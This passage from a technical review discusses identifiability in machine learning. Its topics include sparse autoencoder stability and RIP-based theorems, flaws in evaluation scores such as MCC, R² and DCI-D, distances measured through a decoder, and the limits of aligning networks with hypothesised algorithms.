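With reconstruction errors, atoms that are nearly dependent cause trouble too, and the spark does not detect them. The restricted isometry property (RIP), from the theory of compressed sensing, does. A dictionary has it at level δ if

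(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of active latents. If this holds for 2k active latents and some δ below 1, different codes with k active latents decode to clearly different points. In the three-atom example, e₁ and d alone satisfy it with δ = 0.71. For all three atoms, the code (1, 1, −√2) decodes to zero, so δ has to be 1.

Nobody can verify the property directly for a large dictionary, because 4,096 atoms have more than 10¹⁶⁹ subsets of size 80. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations of atoms that arise from the data. Under their approximate RIP, the inequality must hold for all codes on the atoms active in either of two randomly drawn activations. In the three-atom example, this condition fails if some activations use e₁ and e₂ and others use e₁ and d.

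Their main theorem concerns two autoencoders that satisfy approximate RIP at a level δ < 1 and reconstruct every activation to within ε. It also assumes that the data are bounded, that each atom is the only one shared by some two observed active sets, and that the codes on each active set fill a region of full dimension. Then a single signed permutation matches the dictionaries and the codes, with errors that shrink to zero in proportion to ε. The proof treats each active set as a flat patch, the subspace spanned by its atoms:

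1. Take all activations for which the first autoencoder uses the active set S. The second has finitely many active sets, so one of them, T, covers a sizeable share of these activations. That share includes k activations pointing in sufficiently different directions. Both patches pass close to all of them, so the patches for S and T nearly coincide.
2. Take two active sets of the first autoencoder that share only atom i. Their patches meet in the line through that atom. Approximate RIP keeps patches from being nearly parallel apart from their shared atoms, so the corresponding patches of the second autoencoder also share exactly one atom, and it points almost along the same line.
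3. Repeating this for every atom gives a one-to-one matching. Since all atoms have length 1, only the signs are left.
4. With the dictionaries matched, approximate RIP turns a small difference between reconstructions into a small difference between codes.

After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalised the core of this argument in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found a gap in the first step. Their original assumption guaranteed k varied activations with active set S, but not k that also share an active set in the second autoencoder. The assumption about regions of full dimension closes the gap.

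The theorem is far from covering real autoencoders. For k = 40 and activations of length 1, its condition on ε requires an error below about 0.01, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. The autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error between 0.15 and 0.18, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these autoencoders, though it suggests which properties to aim for.

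### The iSAE experiments

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three steps and trained each version several times with different random seeds:

- **AbsTopK** keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative. With TopK, dictionaries often contain both an atom and nearly its opposite.
- **iSAE** adds a penalty for violating approximate RIP.
- **iSAE-ME** also replaces the one-step encoder by a five-step one.

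The three-atom example shows why one step may not be enough. The dot products of (2, 1) with the atoms are 2, 1 and 2.12. Keeping the two largest as the code gives 2e₁ + 2.12d = (3.5, 1.5), which overshoots because e₁ and d overlap. An encoder converges to the exact code (1, 0, √2) if at each step it takes the dot products of the remaining error with the atoms, adds half of each to the code, and keeps the two largest entries.

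They tested the models on synthetic data with 4,096 known random atoms in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. In the table, "atoms" is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms from two runs. "Codes" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| Model | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: codes | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: codes | DINOv2: atoms | DINOv2: codes |
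|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data, the five-step encoder solved the problem almost completely. AbsTopK found nearly the same atoms in each run, but the runs agreed on only about 26 of 40 active latents. When the researchers computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks atoms one at a time, agreement rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the one-step encoder caused most of the disagreement. The TopK baseline was at a disadvantage here because about half of the true latents were negative, and TopK would need twice as many atoms to represent them.

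The results on real activations were quite different. On Pythia, allowing negative latents gave the biggest gain, raising the number of shared active latents from about 23 to 31 out of 40. The RIP penalty then lowered the agreement on Pythia, but raised it on DINOv2. On both networks, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the least consistent codes. Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation, but real activations may also not be sums of 40 atoms from a list of 4,096, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Greater stability didn't make the latents clearly more useful. TopK was the best of the four at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, and all four did about equally well when a classifier had to recognise known concepts from a few latents.

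### Two retraining studies

Before this work, two groups had trained SAEs repeatedly on Pythia-160M and reached apparently opposite conclusions. Paulo and Belrose found that most features depend on the random seed, while Song and colleagues found that runs can agree well. Both groups matched latents one-to-one to maximise total similarity, but they measured different things.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
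|---|---|---|
| Weights compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder |
| Score | Share of latents with the same counterpart in both matchings and cosines of at least 0.7 | Average absolute cosine |
| Activations | Output of the sixth feed-forward block | Running sum of layer outputs, layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Result | 42% shared | 0.80 |

An average does not show how the similarities are distributed. If 60 per cent of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.55, the average would be 0.79, but only 60 per cent would pass a threshold of 0.7. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well would lower the share further. Choosing the best match among thousands of atoms also raises the average, even between unrelated dictionaries.

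Even allowing for the scoring, Song and colleagues' runs probably did agree more, since 83 per cent of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58. One likely reason is dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as the number of latents grows, and on the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30 per cent were shared. Song and colleagues also chose their training settings to maximise agreement, so 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve rather than what an arbitrary published SAE is likely to have. The difference in training length works the other way, because longer training increased the overlap.

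Paulo and Belrose found that the older design with a penalty is more stable than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different networks (GPT-2 and Pythia), and Song and colleagues attribute the older design's poor score partly to its many rarely active latents. Rare latents are generally less reproducible. In their TopK models, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Neither study compared the codes, but Nelson and colleagues did.

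The latents that don't recur still have some structure in common across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations and counted how often each atom had a close match in the other runs. About 52 per cent recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. Deleting unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable ones, but the unstable atoms of different runs spanned similar subspaces.

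Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating data from 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the atoms in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is another case of the three-atom problem, since any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent. Different runs find the same plane but different atoms within it.

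More training data helps only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of the GPT-2 latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to the reference's, but only 2 per cent of the latents strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the latents are reproducible.

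### Does a network have real features?

Agreement between runs does not show structural identifiability, meaning that the SAE has found the features the network really uses. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite for structural identifiability, but SAEs can closely match the true features without agreeing fully with each other. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on simulated data generated from only 80 true atoms. The learned dictionaries matched the true atoms with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because the runs filled their spare latents differently.

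Runs can also agree on the wrong atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-atom dictionary describes a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square", while a nine-atom dictionary, with one atom for each combination, uses only one. A strong preference for sparsity could therefore lead every run to learn a "blue square" atom, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

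Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for real features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that every activation is a sum, with positive weights, of at most k atoms from one true dictionary that satisfies the lower half of the RIP inequality. If every combination of k atoms occurs in the data with varied weights, no other dictionary of this kind can describe all activations exactly with fewer active atoms, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2k active atoms for some activation. They also prove that a dictionary with too few atoms still recovers the most common ones, provided that its loss is near the minimum and no two atoms almost always occur together. The smaller dictionary's atoms should then reappear in larger ones.

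They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70 per cent of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their atoms, while principal directions shared at most 15 per cent. This is evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary. But the theorem assumes that true atoms exist and that all combinations of them occur, and the second assumption is implausible for real text. The tests also found far more matches than the theory guarantees, so something other than true atoms could have produced the additional ones. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, for example, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary size.

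A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports the view that stable features reflect something the network has learned. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. An automated system still found convincing descriptions for many of the latents, so a plausible label is much weaker evidence of learned structure than reproducibility is.

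Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The team also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, and a latent for "Einstein" split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Peng and colleagues reply that latents mixing concepts this way occur in small dictionaries and disappear in large ones. In their tests, a latent for words beginning with "a" split into latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" as the dictionary grew, then came back at the largest sizes. The split disappeared when they raised k, the number of active latents, in the smaller dictionaries, so a poor choice of k may have caused it.

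Another objection is to the idea of an atom itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts occupy curved surfaces of low dimension. The days of the week, for example, form a loop in GPT-2's activations. An SAE can represent such a loop with a group of atoms that spans it, or with many atoms that each cover a short stretch. If the loop lies in a plane, two perpendicular atoms are enough if their weights can be positive or negative. Any rotated pair works equally well, so the choice of pair is arbitrary even though the plane is a real property of the network.

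## Scores and conclusions that survive the remaining symmetry

In the weekday example, users of different sparse autoencoders can safely describe the plane that contains the loop, but not what either atom stands for. When a family A of bijections remains, a conclusion is trustworthy only if it is the same for the latents z and a(z), for every map a in A, and this rule covers every case so far. Similarly, if a theorem guarantees recovery up to A, a score for how well an encoder recovers the latents should reach its maximum exactly when the encoder is a∘g⁻¹ for some a in A.

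### Three scores and the maps they allow

Researchers usually test an identifiability theorem by generating data from known latents, training an encoder, and computing a score between 0 and 1. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning. The three most common scores were the mean correlation coefficient (25 papers), R² (9) and DCI (2).

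The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between true and learned latents, matched one-to-one to maximise that average. It equals 1 if the learned latents are the true ones permuted and rescaled. If it uses rank correlations, it also equals 1 for continuous componentwise bijections.

To compute R², one regresses each true latent linearly on all the learned ones and averages the share of variance explained. The score equals 1 whenever an invertible affine map relates the learned latents to the true ones. With a flexible enough nonlinear regression, it would equal 1 for every bijection and could no longer show which family the map belongs to.

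The disentanglement part of DCI, or DCI-D, also starts by predicting each true latent, then measures how important each learned latent was for each prediction. Each learned latent gets the value 1 − H(p)/log d, where p contains the shares of its importance across the d true latents and H is the entropy. This value is 1 if the learned latent helps to predict only one true latent, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. DCI-D is the average of these values, weighted by the importance of each learned latent.

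Suppose an encoder rotates two independent latents, each with variance 1, by 45°. Its MCC is 0.71, its R² is 1 and its DCI-D is 0. If the theorem guarantees recovery up to affine maps, the encoder is perfect and only R² shows this. If the theorem guarantees recovery up to permutation and scaling, the encoder has failed and R² doesn't show it.

### Correlated latents

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders defined by formulas rather than trained, so optimisation errors could not cause a wrong score. Most tests used five true latents, 1,000 samples and five random seeds.

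Many theorems allow correlated latents, but correlation changes the MCC of a fixed encoder. Suppose the learned latents are z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂, and the true latents have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The formula of Joshi and colleagues then gives an MCC of (1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ).

| Correlation ρ | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

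The encoder mixes the latents to the same degree at every ρ. At ρ = 0.9 it looks almost perfect, because z₁ and z₂ are so similar that a mixture of them correlates strongly with both. In the experiments, encoders that mixed the latents reached an MCC of 0.97. Their DCI-D scores were near zero, which makes them hard to distinguish from an encoder that has learned nothing. R² was unaffected because the encoders were linear.

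Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC of a mixing encoder tends to 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. This is true of most mixtures, but not of an encoder that outputs the sum and difference of two latents. Its MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9, because the difference hardly correlates with either latent.

### A circuit with a resistor

Some latents are exact functions of others. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a current I flowing through a resistor. The ambient temperature T determines the resistance, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and the voltage is V = IR. An engineer can measure all four quantities, but only two can vary freely.

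An encoder that outputs only T and I has therefore lost nothing, while one that outputs only T and R has lost the current. The MCC is 1 for both because it averages only over matched pairs. In a test with ten independent latents, the MCC stayed at 1 even when the encoder kept only one. R² fell in proportion to the number kept, to about 0.1 for a single latent.

Joshi and colleagues report conflicting results for DCI-D. They prove that with unlimited data the score is perfect however many independent latents the encoder drops, because nothing helps to predict a dropped latent, so it gets no weight in the average. In their overview, DCI-D is perfect even with nine of ten latents lost. In a separate test, however, the score declines steadily as the encoder drops latents. The difference may come from how importance is measured. Regression coefficients for an unpredictable latent are close to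 zero, but decision tree software often rescales the importances for each predicted latent to add up to 1, so an unpredictable latent counts as much as any other.

R² and DCI-D can stay high after a harmless omission if the dropped latent depends on only one other. Both stayed near 1 when the encoder dropped z₂ = z₁³. When the dropped latent was a function of two others, as V is of I and R, both fell as if information had been lost. DCI-D can also fall below 1 for a perfect encoder. If the learned latents are 2T, −R, 0.5I and 3V, either of the first two is enough to predict both T and R, so a nonlinear predictor divides the importance between them, which lowers the score.

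### Many latents and few samples

An encoder may also have more learned latents than there are true ones. Suppose it stores each true latent as a sine and a cosine, which determine the value only together. The MCC matches each true latent with only one of the two and is about 0.85. When the encoder spreads each true latent over ten learned ones, the MCC drops to about 0.65, although no information is lost. DCI-D works well for these encoders but gives misleading scores for linear mixtures. It rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of learned latents grows from 1.5 to 10 times the number of true ones, even though every learned latent remains a mixture.

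A random encoder should score 0 on every measure, but in a sample of size n, the correlation between unrelated variables typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n. The MCC uses the best match for each true latent among m candidates, which raises a random encoder's expected score to roughly √(2·log m/n). Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for a random encoder with half as many latents as samples.

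That figure, 0.83, is probably too high. The formula value listed beside it, 0.48, corresponds to ten latents and 20 samples. With 20 samples, a single correlation between unrelated Gaussian variables exceeds 0.8 about once in 40,000 cases, so the average of ten matched correlations can't plausibly reach 0.83. It could with four samples, which is the number left if the MCC was computed on the fifth of the data that the study sets aside for testing predictors.

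Joshi and colleagues advise against using the MCC when m/n, the ratio of code entries to samples, exceeds 0.1. But by their own formula, this ratio is a poor guide to how high a random encoder will score. For a language model with 4,096 entries per code and 500 samples, the ratio is about 8, yet the formula gives a chance score of only 0.18. They also recommend reporting the score of a random encoder with the same m and n next to the real one, which avoids this problem.

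R² is the most robust of the three scores. Correlated latents and random encoders hardly affect it. But it collapsed when tested on an encoder that had extra latents and stored the true ones nonlinearly, and it does not reveal that V is redundant. It also cannot show that an encoder has separated individual latents, because every rotation gets a perfect score.

Two experiments described earlier used scores that suit the symmetry left in each case. Khemakhem and colleagues used correlations between matched latents, because changing variances leave permutations with scaling. With five latents and 40,000 samples, a random encoder would have scored about 0.01. Klindt and colleagues used R² for LeJEPA, because its theorem leaves an orthogonal map.

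### Two laboratories with equivalent models

A conclusion drawn from the latents needs a similar check. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe each use of a model as a task, made up of a rule that selects points in the latent space and a calculation that turns them into an output. A task is identifiable if any two models that fit the same unlimited data equally well give the same output. They prove that this holds exactly when the output stays the same under every indeterminacy map available from the fitted model.

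Suppose two laboratories have fitted equivalent models whose latents are related by z̃ = 5 − z, as in the example with two labelled environments. If each decodes the latent value 2, the first gets the observation for z = 2 and the second gets the one for z = 3. Their results match for every latent value only if the indeterminacy map is the identity. In a causal model of the latents, setting a variable to 2 is an intervention, so the laboratories would report different effects for what they think is the same experiment.

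Researchers often illustrate a latent by encoding an image, shifting one latent by δ and decoding the result. The laboratories get the same picture only if

a(z + δeₖ) = a(z) + δeₖ,

where eₖ is the unit vector along latent k. If this holds for every z, δ and k, one can reach any point from 0 by moving along one axis at a time, and a(z) = z + a(0). The indeterminacy map must therefore be a shift. With z̃ = 5 − z, both laboratories add 1, but the first increases the true latent and the second decreases it. After a rotation by 45°, a shift along one latent changes two true latents at once.

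A task is more robust when its latent points are chosen through observations. Instead of shifting the first latent by 1, the laboratories can add the difference between the codes of two agreed images to the code of a third. If their latents differ by an affine map a, then a(z₃ + z₂ − z₁) = a(z₃) + a(z₂) − a(z₁), so both laboratories decode the same picture.

An independence test is unaffected by a different family, the componentwise invertible maps. To test whether X₁ causes X₂ or the reverse, some methods fit a model with two independent latents. If X₁ is the cause, it is independent of the latent that stands for the other influences on X₂, and applying an invertible function to that latent doesn't make it dependent on X₁. Xi and Bloem-Reddy add that the causal analysis itself can determine the right order of the latents. A rotation would invalidate the test. For example, if X₁ = z₁ and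 X₂ = z₁ + z₂, then X₁ is independent of z₂ but not of (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

| Task | Maps that leave the output unchanged |
|---|---|
| Decode a chosen latent value, whatever the value | Identity |
| Shift one latent by a chosen amount and decode | Shifts |
| Measure the straight-line distance between two codes | Orthogonal maps and shifts |
| Decode the midpoint between the codes of two observations | Affine maps |
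| Check whether some linear function of the code gives a quantity | Affine maps |
| Test whether an observed variable is independent of a given latent | Componentwise maps, once the order is settled |
| Measure the length of a path through the decoder | All smooth bijections with a smooth inverse |

### Distances measured through the decoder

The last row covers the largest family. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) measure the length of a path in the latent space by decoding it and adding up the small changes in the observation along the way. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them.

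A small step dz changes the observation by J·dz, where J is the decoder's matrix of partial derivatives. In an equivalent model with latents a(z), the same step is J_a·dz, where J_a is the matrix of partial derivatives of a, and the decoder's matrix is J·J_a⁻¹. The observation changes by J·J_a⁻¹·J_a·dz = J·dz in that model too. Lengths, angles, areas, volumes and curvature measured in observation space are therefore the same in both models.

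For example, suppose the observations lie on a half circle of radius 1. The first laboratory's latent is the angle θ and the second's is θ³ + θ. We can compare the points at 0°, 90° and 180°.

| Measure of distance | From 0° to 90° | From 90° to 180° |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the first laboratory's codes | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Difference between the second laboratory's codes | 5.45 | 28.70 |
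| Length through either decoder | 1.57 | 1.57 |

From its codes, the second laboratory would conclude that the last two points are over five times as far apart as the first two. Measured through the decoder, the two distances are equal in both models. They exceed the straight-line distance of 1.41 between the observations because the path has to stay on the circle.

The theorem requires a closed and bounded latent space and smooth, injective decoders that share the same data manifold and have linearly independent derivatives at every point. Syrota and colleagues also show that straight-line distances between codes can be identifiable only if the data manifold has no curvature. The isometric decoders of Nelson and colleagues fall under this case.

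They tested the idea by training 30 models with different seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. Distances measured through the decoder varied less than straight-line distances, both for handwritten digits with an injective decoder and for photographs of faces with a decoder that may not be injective. They used an ensemble of eight decoders to measure the distances through the decoder, which may account for some of the extra stability.

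An identifiable distance still depends on how one compares observations. In slightly blurred images of a moving square, pixel distances make the same move twice as long if the square is four times as large. All laboratories that use pixel distances would agree on the result, although it is a poor measure of how far the square has moved. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which help in choosing how to compare observations. Computing the distance also requires an optimisation to find the shortest path between each pair of points.

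Distances don't show which latent direction belongs to which factor. Syrota and colleagues therefore say their approach does not immediately apply to many causal questions, which require separate latents that can be independent.

### Planning with rotated latents

A robot can plan its movements in a learned latent space without recovering the true latents exactly, as long as the remaining symmetry doesn't change which actions are best. Klindt and colleagues consider an encoder that recovers the latents up to an orthogonal matrix Q, as LeJEPA does under the assumptions of its theorem. A plan is a sequence of actions, and its cost is the expected sum of a cost for each step and one for the final state. If these costs don't change when the state is rotated or reflected, planning with the learned latents gives the same best actions and the same total cost as planning with the true ones. This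 is because each action leads from Qz to Qz′ with the same probability as from z to z′, and Qz has the same cost as z.

Taken literally, the condition is restrictive, because a cost that is the same for every rotation of the state can depend only on the action and the state's distance from the origin. The cost ‖z − z*‖² for reaching a particular goal z* changes if only z is rotated. The result still holds if the goal is given as an image, because the same encoder maps that image to Qz*, and ‖Qz − Qz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖. A cost that counts errors in the first joint ten times as much as errors in the second would not carry over, since the learned latents may mix the joints.

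Klindt and colleagues drew a straight line between the codes of a start image and a goal image of the two-jointed robot arm, then found the images whose codes were nearest to points on the line. Over 30 pairs, the encoder trained on Gaussian data gave paths about as short as a straight line in the true joint angles, while the encoder trained on a control policy's trajectories gave longer ones. Across all the models, paths were shorter when R² was higher. This supports the importance of linear recovery, but it doesn't test whether the map is orthogonal, because every affine map keeps straight lines straight.

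### Aligning a network with an algorithm

So far the family of maps followed from the model and the data, but in some interpretability work the researcher chooses it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model completes "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" by using a hidden variable for the order of the names. To test this, they look for an alignment map, a bijection φ of the activations in one layer, and assign some coordinates of φ(h) to the variable. They run the model on two sentences with different name orders, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, apply φ⁻¹ and compute the remaining layers. If the model uses the variable, it should output "Kristi" instead of "Juana". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches that of the hypothesized algorithm.

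Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any bijection, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
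- The steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem works because a swap, which copies coordinates from one run into another, usually produces a combination that no real input gives. φ⁻¹ is unconstrained at such a point, so it can send the point to any activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. A successful alignment may therefore be due more to the map than to the network.

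Sutter and colleagues tested invertible neural networks as alignment maps. On the name task, these maps reached perfect accuracy for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

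The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. On a task that compares pairs of vectors, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy even with the nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

Allowing only linear or orthogonal maps avoids the theorem but still allows some false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with a number coordinate n, which makes the next verb "are" when positive and "is" when negative, and a gender coordinate g, which nothing in the model uses. Suppose a sentence about a man has g = −1 and n = −0.5, and one about a woman has g = 1 and n = −0.5. Both lead to "is". Now use the sum g + n and the difference g − n as coordinates, which is a rotation by 45° apart from scale and sign. Copying the woman's sum, 0.5, into the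 man's sentence and keeping his difference, −0.5, gives n = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the verb becomes "are". The swap makes it look as if gender controlled the verb. Using maps slightly more general than rotations, they found such features in models trained on two tasks, agreement between words and the addition of two-digit numbers. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a true match, even with linear maps.

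*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under corresponding interventions carries over to any bijective rewriting of the network's variables, so this agreement doesn't determine where in the network a variable is represented.

Another reply is to accept the theorem but require more than a match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that an unrestricted alignment is enough to say that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but that a good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves a puzzle by judging whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. The paper cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find variables inside language models and could then predict the models' behaviour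 on variants of a task.

Sutter and colleagues found that this demand excludes some alignments. Their nonlinear map had low accuracy on the name task when the test sentences contained names absent from training. But new inputs would not reveal that the gender coordinate is unused, because it distinguishes men from women in new sentences as well as old ones.
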